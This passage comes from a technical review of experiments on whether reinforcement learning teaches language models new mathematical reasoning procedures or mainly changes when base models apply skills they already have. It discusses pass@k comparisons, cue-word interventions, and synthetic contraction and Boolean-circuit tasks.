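| Opening "Alright" | 13.23% | 35% |
| "Alright", then the base model's favorite at disagreement positions | 14.74% | 51% |
| Full replacement rule | 18.44% | 90.5% |

"Alright" contains no information about the problem, so it is a much cleaner test of what the base model can already do than 250 borrowed tokens or the hybrid models in which a thinking model selects steering vectors. However, its effect is hard to estimate, because adding "I", which the trained model also writes, halves the improvement, and the base model's unaided score varied between about 8.2% and 10.3% across runs.

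Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) report a much larger effect in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*. They searched for two-token openings that a base model was already likely to write, and selected the one after which its sampled answers agreed most often. For Qwen3-14B, this was "Alright" and a comma, which raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 72% to 87%, about the level of its RLVR version. For Olmo-3-7B, it was a period with a blank line, followed by "Okay", which raised accuracy from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for the version trained with reinforcement learning. In their own training runs, reinforcement learning raised the probability of these openings from 4% to 58% for Qwen and from 14% to 65% for Olmo.

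The difference from the 35% could have several causes. Wang and colleagues used larger models and allowed almost four times as many tokens per response. They also trained their Qwen model on MATH problems. Zhang and colleagues used a different set of 17,000 problems, which may have taught their model more than an opening could provide.

The opening also changes the text that follows. Olmo used phrases that announce a check in 97% of its responses that began with the "Okay" cue, but in only 5% of those that began with "To". This is good evidence that Olmo could already check its work usefully, since nobody changed its weights or told it anything about the problem.

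But Olmo learned much of this association from reasoning texts that other models had written. "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning texts in its mid-training data. To test the connection, Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token mid-training mix and trained the model again. The retrained model scored 37.2% on MATH-500 when its responses started with "Chicken", compared with 2.4% for the model trained on the unedited mix. The original cue had helped somewhat even before mid-training, so its effect doesn't depend entirely on these texts. None of the openings the researchers tried was effective for Llama-3.1-8B.

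The same study shows that the position of the cue matters, even with the same word and model. Inserting "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph gave Olmo an accuracy of 69% to 71%, but inserting it at the start of the third to sixth gave only 23% to 30%, below the 38% without any cue. However, choosing a style of solution at the start is a different skill from noticing a mistake partway through.

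### Forcing "Wait"

In the experiment on Qwen3-4B, with the opening "Alright" held fixed, the later replacements add another 5.2 points (95% interval 3.1 to 7.6), or 56% of the total gain. Reflective words are an obvious possible explanation, since the trained model writes "Wait" about 5.7 times per response and the base model only 0.3 times.

Zhang and colleagues wrote fixed rules to insert these words without using the trained model. One rule forced "Wait" when the base model began a new section header right after a formula. Another forced "Re", the first piece of words like "Re-examining", in similar places.

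| Rule | Pass@1 |
|---|---|
| None | 10.00% |
| Force "Wait" | 4.48% |
| Force "Re" | 4.32% |
| Force both | 2.29% |

Making "Re" more probable without forcing it gave an accuracy of about 8.5%, within the variation between runs. In another test, the program forced "Wait" wherever it was among the base model's five most probable tokens. Accuracy fell to 6.25%, and all 282 responses with at least six insertions were wrong, although the trained model uses the word about that often and does well.

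These results rule out the simple idea that the trained model does better because it writes "Wait" more often. They are weaker evidence against reflection itself, because the rules were crude. A header after a formula often marks an ordinary transition, and interrupting there can derail a solution that was going well. A rule that responded to signs of a mistake might do much better.

### What the borrowed tokens contain

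To see what the replacement rule supplies, Zhang and colleagues examined 38 correct responses to 19 problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. The base model may still be able to solve some of them, since with 256 attempts it solves as many of the 120 problems as the trained model does. The 38 responses contained 9,099 replacements that changed the text.

| Type of replacement | Share |
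|---|---|
| Ordinary content words, such as paraphrases and other wording | 74.7% |
| Mathematical formatting | 11.8% |
| First-person pronouns | 4.8% |
| Numbers | 2.2% |
| Opening and pause words, such as "Alright" and "Wait" | 2.1% |
| Section headers | 2.0% |
| Punctuation | 1.9% |
| The prefix "Re" | 0.5% |

Some of the pause words come at the right moment. In one response, the trained model supplies "Wait" after "Total = 404 + 405 = 809.", and the text continues "but we need to ensure that we are not double-counting."

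A longer example comes from an AIME 2025 problem, which is to count the pairs of integers between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12*x*² − *xy* − 6*y*² = 0. The equation factors into two families of solutions, with 51 and 67 pairs. The response adds them to get 118, and the base model's most likely next token would start a new section. The trained model writes "Wait" instead. The base model then writes most of a check for overlap, finds that (0, 0) belongs to both families, and corrects the total to 117. On its own, the base model never answered 117 in 16 attempts. This is what "when, not how" would predict, since the base model could do the check but hadn't started it.

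Other replacements supply part of the solution by correcting the content of a step, whether or not they also affect its timing. In a geometry problem, the base model's most likely continuation was "DA = 0", and the trained model changed the length to 6, which fixed the position of a corner. In a game where players may remove one or four tokens, the base model's most likely continuation was 2, which the rules forbid, and the trained model supplied 4 and 1.

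A borrowed token can also raise a doubt at the right point without fixing the error. In a problem about a rhombus on a hyperbola, the response assumes that the diagonals lie along the coordinate axes, and the borrowed token leads to "Wait, is that necessarily the case?" The diagonals don't have to lie there, but the response keeps the assumption and ends with a wrong answer. The trained model fails the same problem in all 16 attempts.

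### Where to intervene and which token to write

Under the replacement rule, the trained model determines both where to intervene and which token to write, so the rule's success doesn't show which of the two matters. Writing the base model's own favorite tokens at the disagreement positions partly separates them. This added 1.5 points to the effect of "Alright", and the full rule added a further 3.7, so most of the benefit beyond "Alright" depends on the trained model's choice of token. But the comparison doesn't cleanly test timing, because the base model's favorite at these positions is by definition not the token the trained model prefers. If the right move is to pause and check, the base model's favorite may be a word that continues the current reasoning.

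Borrowed tokens can carry abilities from outside the base model. Shen and colleagues let the thinking version of Qwen3-8B write single tokens for the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B-Base. With about 13% of tokens borrowed, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 13.0% to 52.4%, above the 43.4% of the small model's own thinking version. Much of the gain beyond 43.4% presumably came from the larger model's knowledge. This is less of a worry in the Qwen3-4B experiment, where the borrowed tokens came from a model of the same size, trained from the same base model. Even so, 250 borrowed tokens, like the hybrids' steering choices, could in principle carry far more information than an AIME answer contains.

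Shen and colleagues also offer evidence that the position of the borrowed tokens matters. Borrowing the 4% of tokens where the models disagreed most gave 29.1%, while borrowing 25% at random positions gave 26.4%. However, the models usually choose the same token, so a large share of the random swaps would have replaced a token with itself.

Some evidence suggests that the right tokens don't have to come from a stronger model. Akgül and colleagues trained a small adapter on a base model's correct and incorrect attempts at 50 problems, to adjust the model's choices only where it was uncertain. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 50.2% on MATH-500 with the adapter, compared with 49.6% for its SimpleRL version. Their comparison at larger sizes is less reliable because their test settings seem to have lowered some trained models' scores. They measured Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B at 64.6% on MATH-500, while Kou and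 colleagues measured it at 91.4%.

Zhang and colleagues propose a more direct test of "when, not how". It would keep only the reflective replacements, such as "Wait", at the positions the trained model selects. In the 38 responses they examined, this would leave about five borrowed tokens after the opening, instead of about 240. The result would be compared with that of a rule that inserts reflective words equally often. If the well-placed words recovered much of the 5.2 points, timing would explain most of the later gain, but if they recovered little, the gain would have to come from the ordinary content words.

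## Whether training adds solutions and procedures the base model lacked

Another way to test a base model is to give it more attempts without changing it. If it eventually solves every problem that the trained model solves, training hasn't added solutions, at least on those problems. The base model solved all 29 of Du and colleagues' problems within 64 attempts, but they came from an easy benchmark. Larger tests on harder mathematics mostly give the same result. The best evidence that training does add procedures comes from artificial tasks in which researchers control what the model has learned beforehand. In these tasks, reinforcement learning produces procedures that the starting model practically never writes.

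### Base models catch up at large *k*

Yue and colleagues started this part of the debate in 2025 by comparing models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and questions about images. For mathematics, they tested Llama-3.1-8B and several Qwen2.5 models, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. With 128 attempts, the 32B base model solved about 9% more problems on the Minerva benchmark than its trained version.

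On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Another comparison used a block of about 50 programming problems and an instruction-tuned starting model. The trained version solved one problem that the starting model had missed, but missed four that the starting model had solved.

The estimate behind these figures uses *n* samples per problem, of which *c* are correct:

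pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* samples from *n*. For example, if 2 of 256 samples are correct, pass@64 is about 44%. At the right-hand end of their curves, *k* equals *n*, so one correct sample is enough for a problem to count as fully solved.

Yue and colleagues also followed Qwen2.5-7B through GRPO training on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

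| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, test problems | Pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training made the model much better on its first attempt but reduced the number of problems it could solve overall. Much of this decline may come from training too long on a small set. The 450 training steps took the model through the same 2,000 problems about 29 times, and most of the decline on the test problems came after step 150, when pass@1 on them had almost stopped improving. On MATH-500, the models trained with each of the six reinforcement learning algorithms compared scored slightly above the base model at 256 attempts (96.4% to 97.4%, compared with 96.2%). The base models do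 catch up, but whether they overtake the trained models seems to depend on the training and the benchmark.

Training can lose solutions because it reinforces a rare success only when the model happens to produce one. If a model solves a problem in 2% of attempts, a group of eight attempts contains no correct one 85% of the time. Meanwhile, updates from other problems keep changing the model and can make the rare solution even rarer. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the loss to problems like this, which the base model solves only some of the time. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the same mechanism makes it hard to add solutions to problems the model never solves.

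Distillation trains a student model on a teacher's outputs, so it doesn't depend on the student's own successes. In Yue and colleagues' comparison, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved considerably more problems than its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at every number of attempts tested.

### Lucky guesses and missed solutions

Yue and colleagues checked how much lucky guesses inflate pass@k by reading the solutions to the hardest problems each model had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, after they removed guessable problems, the counts were 5 of 6 for the base model and 4 of 6 for the trained model. Lucky guesses therefore explain little of the result and affect both models about equally.

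It isn't always easy to decide whether a solution is sound, though. One base-model solution published as correct answers a problem about how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of the items listed. Qwen2.5-7B got a negative number, recognized that this was impossible and started over. It found another contradiction, tried a different approach and reached the right answer, 73. This is a good example of a base model verifying and backtracking. But it also added 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and took 437 + 2 × 234 to be 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, leaving a correct final equation, so the answer isn't a pure guess, but a strict grader would reject the solution.

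A model that has failed every attempt at a problem may still be able to solve it. After 1,024 failures, its chance of success could still be as high as about 0.3% per attempt, since a model with that chance would fail all 1,024 attempts about 5% of the time. By the same standard, the chance could be over 4% after 64 failures. A training run with millions of attempts could find and amplify solutions this rare.

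Yue and colleagues tried to avoid this limit by measuring how predictable the trained model's solutions are to the base model. They used perplexity, which for a text of *T* tokens is

perplexity = exp( −(1/*T*) × Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | the text before *y*ₜ) )

One paper concludes that the trained model's reasoning paths were already in the base model, because on two AIME problems the base model assigned the trained model's solutions about the same perplexity as the more typical of its own. But perplexity averages over tokens, so it can hide a single improbable but decisive one. In a 1,000-token solution, a token with a probability of one in a million raises perplexity by only about 1.4%, yet the base model would almost never write that solution.

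### Finishing, reliability and reach

One reply to Yue and colleagues is that the training runs they tested were too short. The ProRL project argued in 2025 that prolonged reinforcement learning lets a model solve some problems that the base model failed to solve even with extensive sampling. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) examined ProRL v2, which was trained for 3,000 steps, and 19 other released models. All 20 started from thinking models, so the results concern what further reinforcement learning adds to a thinking model, not how a base model becomes one.

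Yang's starting point is that every score depends on a token limit. A model that runs out of tokens before answering scores zero, however good its reasoning was. The score is therefore

score = share of attempts finished × accuracy of finished attempts

Suppose the starting model finishes 60% of its attempts and gets half of those right, for a score of 30%. After training, it finishes 90% and gets 60% of those right, for a score of 54%. Of the 24-point gain, 18 points come from finishing more often (0.3 × 0.6) and 6 from being right more often after finishing (0.6 × 0.1). Yang calls these parts "finishing" and "reliability."

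The remaining part, reach, covers problems that the starting model finishes in all eight attempts but always gets wrong. Yang takes the trained model's score on these problems and subtracts the starting model's score on the problems that the trained model always gets wrong. The subtraction matters because, with only eight attempts, each model will solve some problems that the other missed by bad luck.

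With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing made up 82% of the change. Giving the starting models more tokens closed much of this gap. On problems selected because the trained models did better at 4,000 tokens, the starting models went from 44% to 80% when allowed 64,000, compared with 68% for the trained models at 4,000. Sixteen of the models had trained with limits that their starting models rarely hit. At those limits, most of the gain in physics scores came from reliability, which added an average of 3.2 points, while finishing added 0.2. Reach averaged 0.3 points on physics across all 20 models and never exceeded 2.1 points on any of the four test sets.

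Yang then checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved. For 121 of them, Yang gave the starting model 56 more attempts.

| What the check of the 121 problems found | Problems |
|---|---|
| The starting model solved it with more attempts | 87 |
| The difference disappeared when both models tried again | 22 |
| The answers differed only in form | 9 |
| The trained model's win held up | 3 |

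Yang read the other 23 without resampling and accepted two more, bringing the total to only 5 of 144 apparent new solutions. This is a good reason to be suspicious of any claim based on a handful of newly solved problems.

Some evidence still supports the case for longer training. Yang's definition of reach leaves out problems that the starting model never got right but sometimes failed to finish. These problems account for about a tenth of the gain for models trained with ample limits and a third for those trained with tight ones, and the starting models solve fewer than half of them even with 64,000 tokens. Counting them as unsolved would raise ProRL v2's reach to 6.7 points. ProRL v2 also accounts for two of the five surviving solutions. But the number of training steps hardly predicted reach across the 16 models for which Yang had it.

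The gain in reliability is also relevant to "when, not how". Yang drew 40 problems that the starting model solved in one to four of eight attempts and the trained model solved more often. Language-model readers identified 26 steps that decided the outcome, and found all of them somewhere in the starting model's own attempts. In 17 of the 26 cases, the starting model also took the step in its wrong solutions but didn't carry it through, which looks more like poor execution than poor timing. According to *Primitives and Paths* (2026), Qin and colleagues had earlier found that reinforcement learning mostly made execution more robust on problems the model already knew how to solve, while weak planning kept it from solving more novel ones.

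### When more attempts can't replace more steps

Repeated sampling is less suitable for testing an agent, a model that acts in several rounds and sees the result of each action. An agent looking for the nationality of a film's director first has to find out who the director is and then search for that person. If it can search only once per attempt, more attempts won't help much. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) therefore varied both the number of attempts and the number of searches allowed in each.

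Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained with GRPO on 200 questions that require searching a small set of paragraphs. For comparison, the same model was fine-tuned on expert solutions to the same questions. The table shows how many of 100 problems of each type each model solved at least once in 64 attempts. Where searching was possible, each attempt allowed up to five searches.

| Type of problem | Starting model | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
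|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no searching | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

On the questions with dependent searches, the trained model scored slightly lower than the starting model with one attempt (33.5% compared with 36.3%) but higher with many. Yue and colleagues found the reverse in mathematics. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expanded what the agent can do.

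The evidence that training expanded what the model can solve is weak. The four-problem difference comes from five problems gained and one lost. If each of those six had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time. A starting model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt would also fail all 64 attempts more than half the time, so Zhai and colleagues can't conclude that it would never solve the five gained problems with more attempts. The contrast with fine-tuning is more convincing, because the model trained with reinforcement learning solved nine of these questions that the fine-tuned model missed, while the fine-tuned model solved only one that the other missed.

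Zhai and colleagues' own account of the mechanism is also closer to Yue and colleagues' than their conclusion suggests. Neither the starting model nor the trained one benefited from more than two searches, so training didn't teach longer chains of searching. Zhai and colleagues found that training mostly shifted probability among strategies the starting model already had, toward those that made better use of the search results.

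### A language with known rules

Even a perfect count of solved problems couldn't show whether a procedure was new, because researchers rarely know what a base model was trained on. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao and colleagues addressed this by pretraining on open datasets. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) went further and invented a small language in which a program can check every step.

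The language has 20 letters, and each letter has one to three possible expansions, which are fixed strings of two to six letters. A contraction replaces an expansion with its letter. No two expansions are the same, so each one contracts to only one letter. If *a* can expand into *qs*, *q* into *nd*, and *s* into *iq*, a model can reduce *ndiq* to *a* in three contractions: *ndiq* → *qiq* → *qs* → *a*.

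Abdulsalam and colleagues pretrained a small transformer from scratch on random chains of steps that each applied one rule. They then used GRPO to train it to contract a long word back to the letter it came from. The reward was 1 if the steps were in the right format and ended in the right letter, and 0 otherwise, regardless of whether the steps followed the rules.

The model could write at most 256 tokens. At the first level of difficulty, the ordinary solution just fits. At the second it is one contraction too long, at the third it is two too long, and the fourth and fifth are harder still. Training used only the first three levels. The pretrained model's results on 16 new problems per level were:

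| Attempts per problem | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 50.0% | 6.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 256 | 50.0% | 12.5% | 6.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 1,024 | 62.5% | 18.8% | 6.3% | 0% | 0% |

After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems at the two hardest levels within 16 attempts. The pretrained model failed all 1,024 attempts at each of the 16 problems tested per level. Sixteen problems is a small sample, but more than 16,000 failures per level mean that the pretrained model's average chance of success at each level is probably below 0.02% per attempt.

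### Shortcuts the model had never seen

To get under the token limit, a model has to do more in each step. If *ae* contracts to *c* and *bc* contracts to *a*, the ordinary way to reduce *bae* is *bae* → *bc* → *a*. The trained model learned to write *bae* → *a* directly, which Abdulsalam and colleagues call a macro contraction. They call it a parallel contraction when the model does two independent contractions at once, such as *dffae* → *bc*, where *dff* becomes *b* and *ae* becomes *c*. They label any other shortcut spurious because it breaks the rules. Neither macro nor parallel contractions appear in the pretraining data as single steps.

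Early in training, the model used few of these shortcuts. Its successful solutions consisted mostly of ordinary contractions, and it became better at those. Macro contractions began to rise around iteration 5,000 and overtook ordinary ones around iteration 12,500, while parallel contractions increased later. By the end, most of the model's macro contractions reused patterns from earlier checkpoints.

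In this case, training led the model to something it couldn't practically reach at the start. The model first became reliable at single steps on problems it could sometimes solve. That made successful shortcuts likely enough to earn rewards, and the shortcuts then let the model solve levels that training had never included. Sampling only the original model would not have revealed this.

The token limit makes the result less dramatic, though. With a larger limit, the ordinary contractions would also lead to the answer, so in principle the pretrained model already had the steps it needed. The trained model gained a shorter procedure, and in Yang's terms some of its gain would count as finishing. But the limit can't fully explain the pretrained model's failures, because even with 1,024 attempts the pretrained model solved only 10 of the 16 problems whose ordinary solution fits within the limit.

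### Learning from failed attempts

Abdulsalam and colleagues compared GRPO with rejection fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate only its own successful attempts. Both methods used the same training problems, group size and reward. Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first but leveled off, while GRPO kept improving, especially on the hardest levels.

The difference wasn't that GRPO tried more shortcuts. Rejection fine-tuning produced plenty of them, but most were spurious. GRPO can filter these out because it also learns from failures. For any feature of a solution, such as a particular shortcut, the direction of GRPO's push depends on

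*k*₊ / *n* − *k*₋ / (*G* − *n*)

where *G* is the number of attempts in the group, *n* the number that succeed, *k*₊ the number of successes with the feature, and *k*₋ the number of failures with it. Suppose two of four attempts succeed, and a spurious shortcut appears in one success and both failures. The result is 1/2 − 2/2 = −1/2, so GRPO makes the shortcut less common. Rejection fine-tuning never sees the failures. It finds the shortcut in half of its examples and teaches the model to copy it.

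The derivation ignores some details of GRPO, including the limit on update size, so it explains the direction of the effect but not its size. It does show how rewarding only the final answer can favor valid steps. An illegal jump to the right letter would have earned the full reward, but most illegal jumps end in the wrong letter.

### Contractions have to come in chains

The pretrained model's tendencies still mattered a great deal. Abdulsalam and colleagues generated the pretraining data with a factor ρ that multiplies the weight of contractions. If a word allows three expansions and one contraction, all with equal weight before ρ is applied, the next step is a contraction with probability 1/4 when ρ = 1 and 4/7 when ρ = 4. A higher ρ makes contractions more common and more likely to follow one another.

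After pretraining with a low ρ, reinforcement learning never reliably led to macro or parallel contractions. With a higher ρ, they appeared earlier and in greater numbers. Because ρ affects both the number of contractions in the data and how many occur in a row, the researchers made another dataset with about as many contractions as the ρ = 2 dataset but fewer in a row. The model pretrained on it behaved much like the ρ = 1 model. The important factor was therefore probably practice at continuing a reduction over several steps, not the total number of contractions.

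Abdulsalam and colleagues say that pretraining supplies the ingredients and reinforcement learning builds the procedures. This fits Gandhi and colleagues' finding with Llama that a base model's behaviors affected how much it gained from the same training. Models with different values of ρ had all seen the same rules, but only some went on to develop shortcuts, so saying that "the base model already had the parts" isn't precise enough.

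### Boolean circuits

In the invented language, *bae* → *a* is a fixed string, so the model might memorize it as an extra rule. Abdulsalam and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B on Boolean circuits, which combine true-or-false inputs through gates such as AND, OR and XOR (true when exactly one of its two inputs is true). The model had to simplify each circuit step by step, and the variable names changed from problem to problem.

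Researchers first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to remove one gate at a time, using unfamiliar tokens for the gates so that it couldn't rely on prior knowledge of them. GRPO then rewarded only the correct final form, with a limit of 128 tokens. Before GRPO, the model solved 39 of 40 circuits whose step-by-step solutions fit the limit, but it rarely solved longer ones even with 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 at the four harder levels with 16 attempts. A program checked every step in these solutions and found at least one valid shortcut in every success on a longer circuit.

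| Shortcut (X and Y can be any expression) | Needed during GRPO training | Correct uses on new circuits |
|---|---|---|
| X XOR (Y XOR Y) → X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X AND (Y XOR NOT Y) → X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X OR (Y XOR Y) → X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X AND Y) OR X → X | No | 0 of 11 |

The first two results rule out memorized strings, since every circuit used different names. The third shows some transfer to a shortcut that training never required. All three depend on recognizing that an expression containing only Y is always true or always false. The last shortcut works differently, and the model never used it. So training taught a reusable but fairly narrow operation.

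This is weaker evidence about base models than the experiment with the invented language, because the baseline was a model that researchers had just fine-tuned to remove one gate at a time. Fine-tuning can suppress abilities a model already had, as Zeng and colleagues found with Mistral. Qwen3-4B's pretraining data probably included a lot of Boolean algebra, so some of what GRPO added may be a return to shortcuts that the fine-tuning had discouraged, although the disguised gates make this less likely.

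### Composing known functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested composition more directly. In their task, a model predicts what a function does to a string of letters. In a made-up example, *f* reverses the string and *g* doubles its last letter, so *g*(*f*(*abc*)) is *cbaa*. The model first learned the individual functions. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for predicting the result of applying two functions in a row.

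The trained model could handle pairs of functions it had not seen together, as well as chains of more than two, which training had never included. The skill also carried over to a different task, as long as the model already knew that task's basic operations. This transfer suggests that the model had learned something general about composing. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these effects.

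In a blog post about the work, Yuan and colleagues object to how others use pass@k, arguing that the gap between base and trained models closes only on tasks where the base model already does reasonably well with many attempts. They also found that reinforcement learning on single functions didn't teach composition, so the training problems had to require it. Abdulsalam and colleagues reply that Yuan's model was a large pretrained one, which may have picked up patterns of composition from ordinary text. If so, reinforcement learning could have amplified those patterns instead of creating them.

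Other experiments also suggest that what a model learns depends on the training problems. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on separate mathematical skills often reached over 69% accuracy on those skills but mostly failed on problems that needed two of them together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on individual skills may not be enough for tasks that combine them, though training on the combined tasks also improves the individual skills.

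*Select and Improve* (2026) conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' result. Its problems chain several calculations in a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements. When supervised training included examples with two calculations, reinforcement learning extended the skill to problems with three to five. Without those examples, reinforcement learning on the longer problems brought no improvement, even though the model could do the individual calculations.

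The number of parts in each problem may explain the conflict. Suppose an untrained model passes a result correctly from one part to the next 10% of the time. It will then manage the single handover in a two-part problem once in 10 attempts, but all four handovers in a five-part problem only once in 10,000. Yuan and colleagues' training could begin with two-part problems, which the model would sometimes solve and be rewarded for. If this is right, both results occur because reinforcement learning needs an occasional success to start from.

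Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found a similar mix of success and failure in Countdown. They drew each solution as a tree, in which every branch is a smaller calculation. In (*a* + *b*) × (*c* − *d*), the work divides evenly between two branches, while in *a* − (*b* × (*c* + *d*)) most of it is in the right branch. Models trained with reinforcement learning could solve problems with more numbers than they had trained on and could build trees of new shapes. The models learned the evenly divided trees first and remained unreliable on those that lean to the right, so their ability to combine steps depended on the structure of the solution rather than being general.

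### Is a new combination a new "how"?

Composing known steps arguably fits the description "when, not how." Venhoff and colleagues count only single operations as mechanisms, so by their definition a model that knows *f* and *g* and learns to apply *g* to the result of *f* has learned only when to use *g*. Reinforcement learning in the invented language also added no new rule. Every valid shortcut follows from rules the model had already seen, and a model with enough tokens could reach the same result without the shortcut.

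The case for calling it a new "how" is that most procedures are combinations of simpler steps. A child who can add and can multiply single digits still has to learn how to do long multiplication, not just when to use each skill. If any sequence of known operations counted as "when", so would every computer program, and the slogan would be true whatever the experiments found. A more useful test is whether the starting model can produce the procedure in a realistic number of attempts, which it couldn't on the hardest levels of the invented language.

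I think the answer depends on whether the intermediate steps stay in the text. If a model writes *bae* → *bc* → *a*, it carries out two familiar operations in order, and "when" describes what it learned reasonably well. But a model that writes *bae* → *a* has to reach *a* without writing *bc*, which it had never done in pretraining. The circuit results make it hard to dismiss this as memorization. Something about how the model computes each step has changed, even if only modestly.

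Backtracking is arguably a composition too, because a model has to notice that something is wrong, return to the last sound step and continue differently. A base model might be able to do each of these separately but almost never do them in sequence. Llama-3.1-8B could be an example, since it represents something that precedes backtracking but doesn't backtrack when steered. It is partly a choice of words whether reinforcement learning then teaches such a model when to backtrack or how to backtrack. Researchers can measure how often the original model completes the whole sequence and how many attempts training takes to produce the first success.
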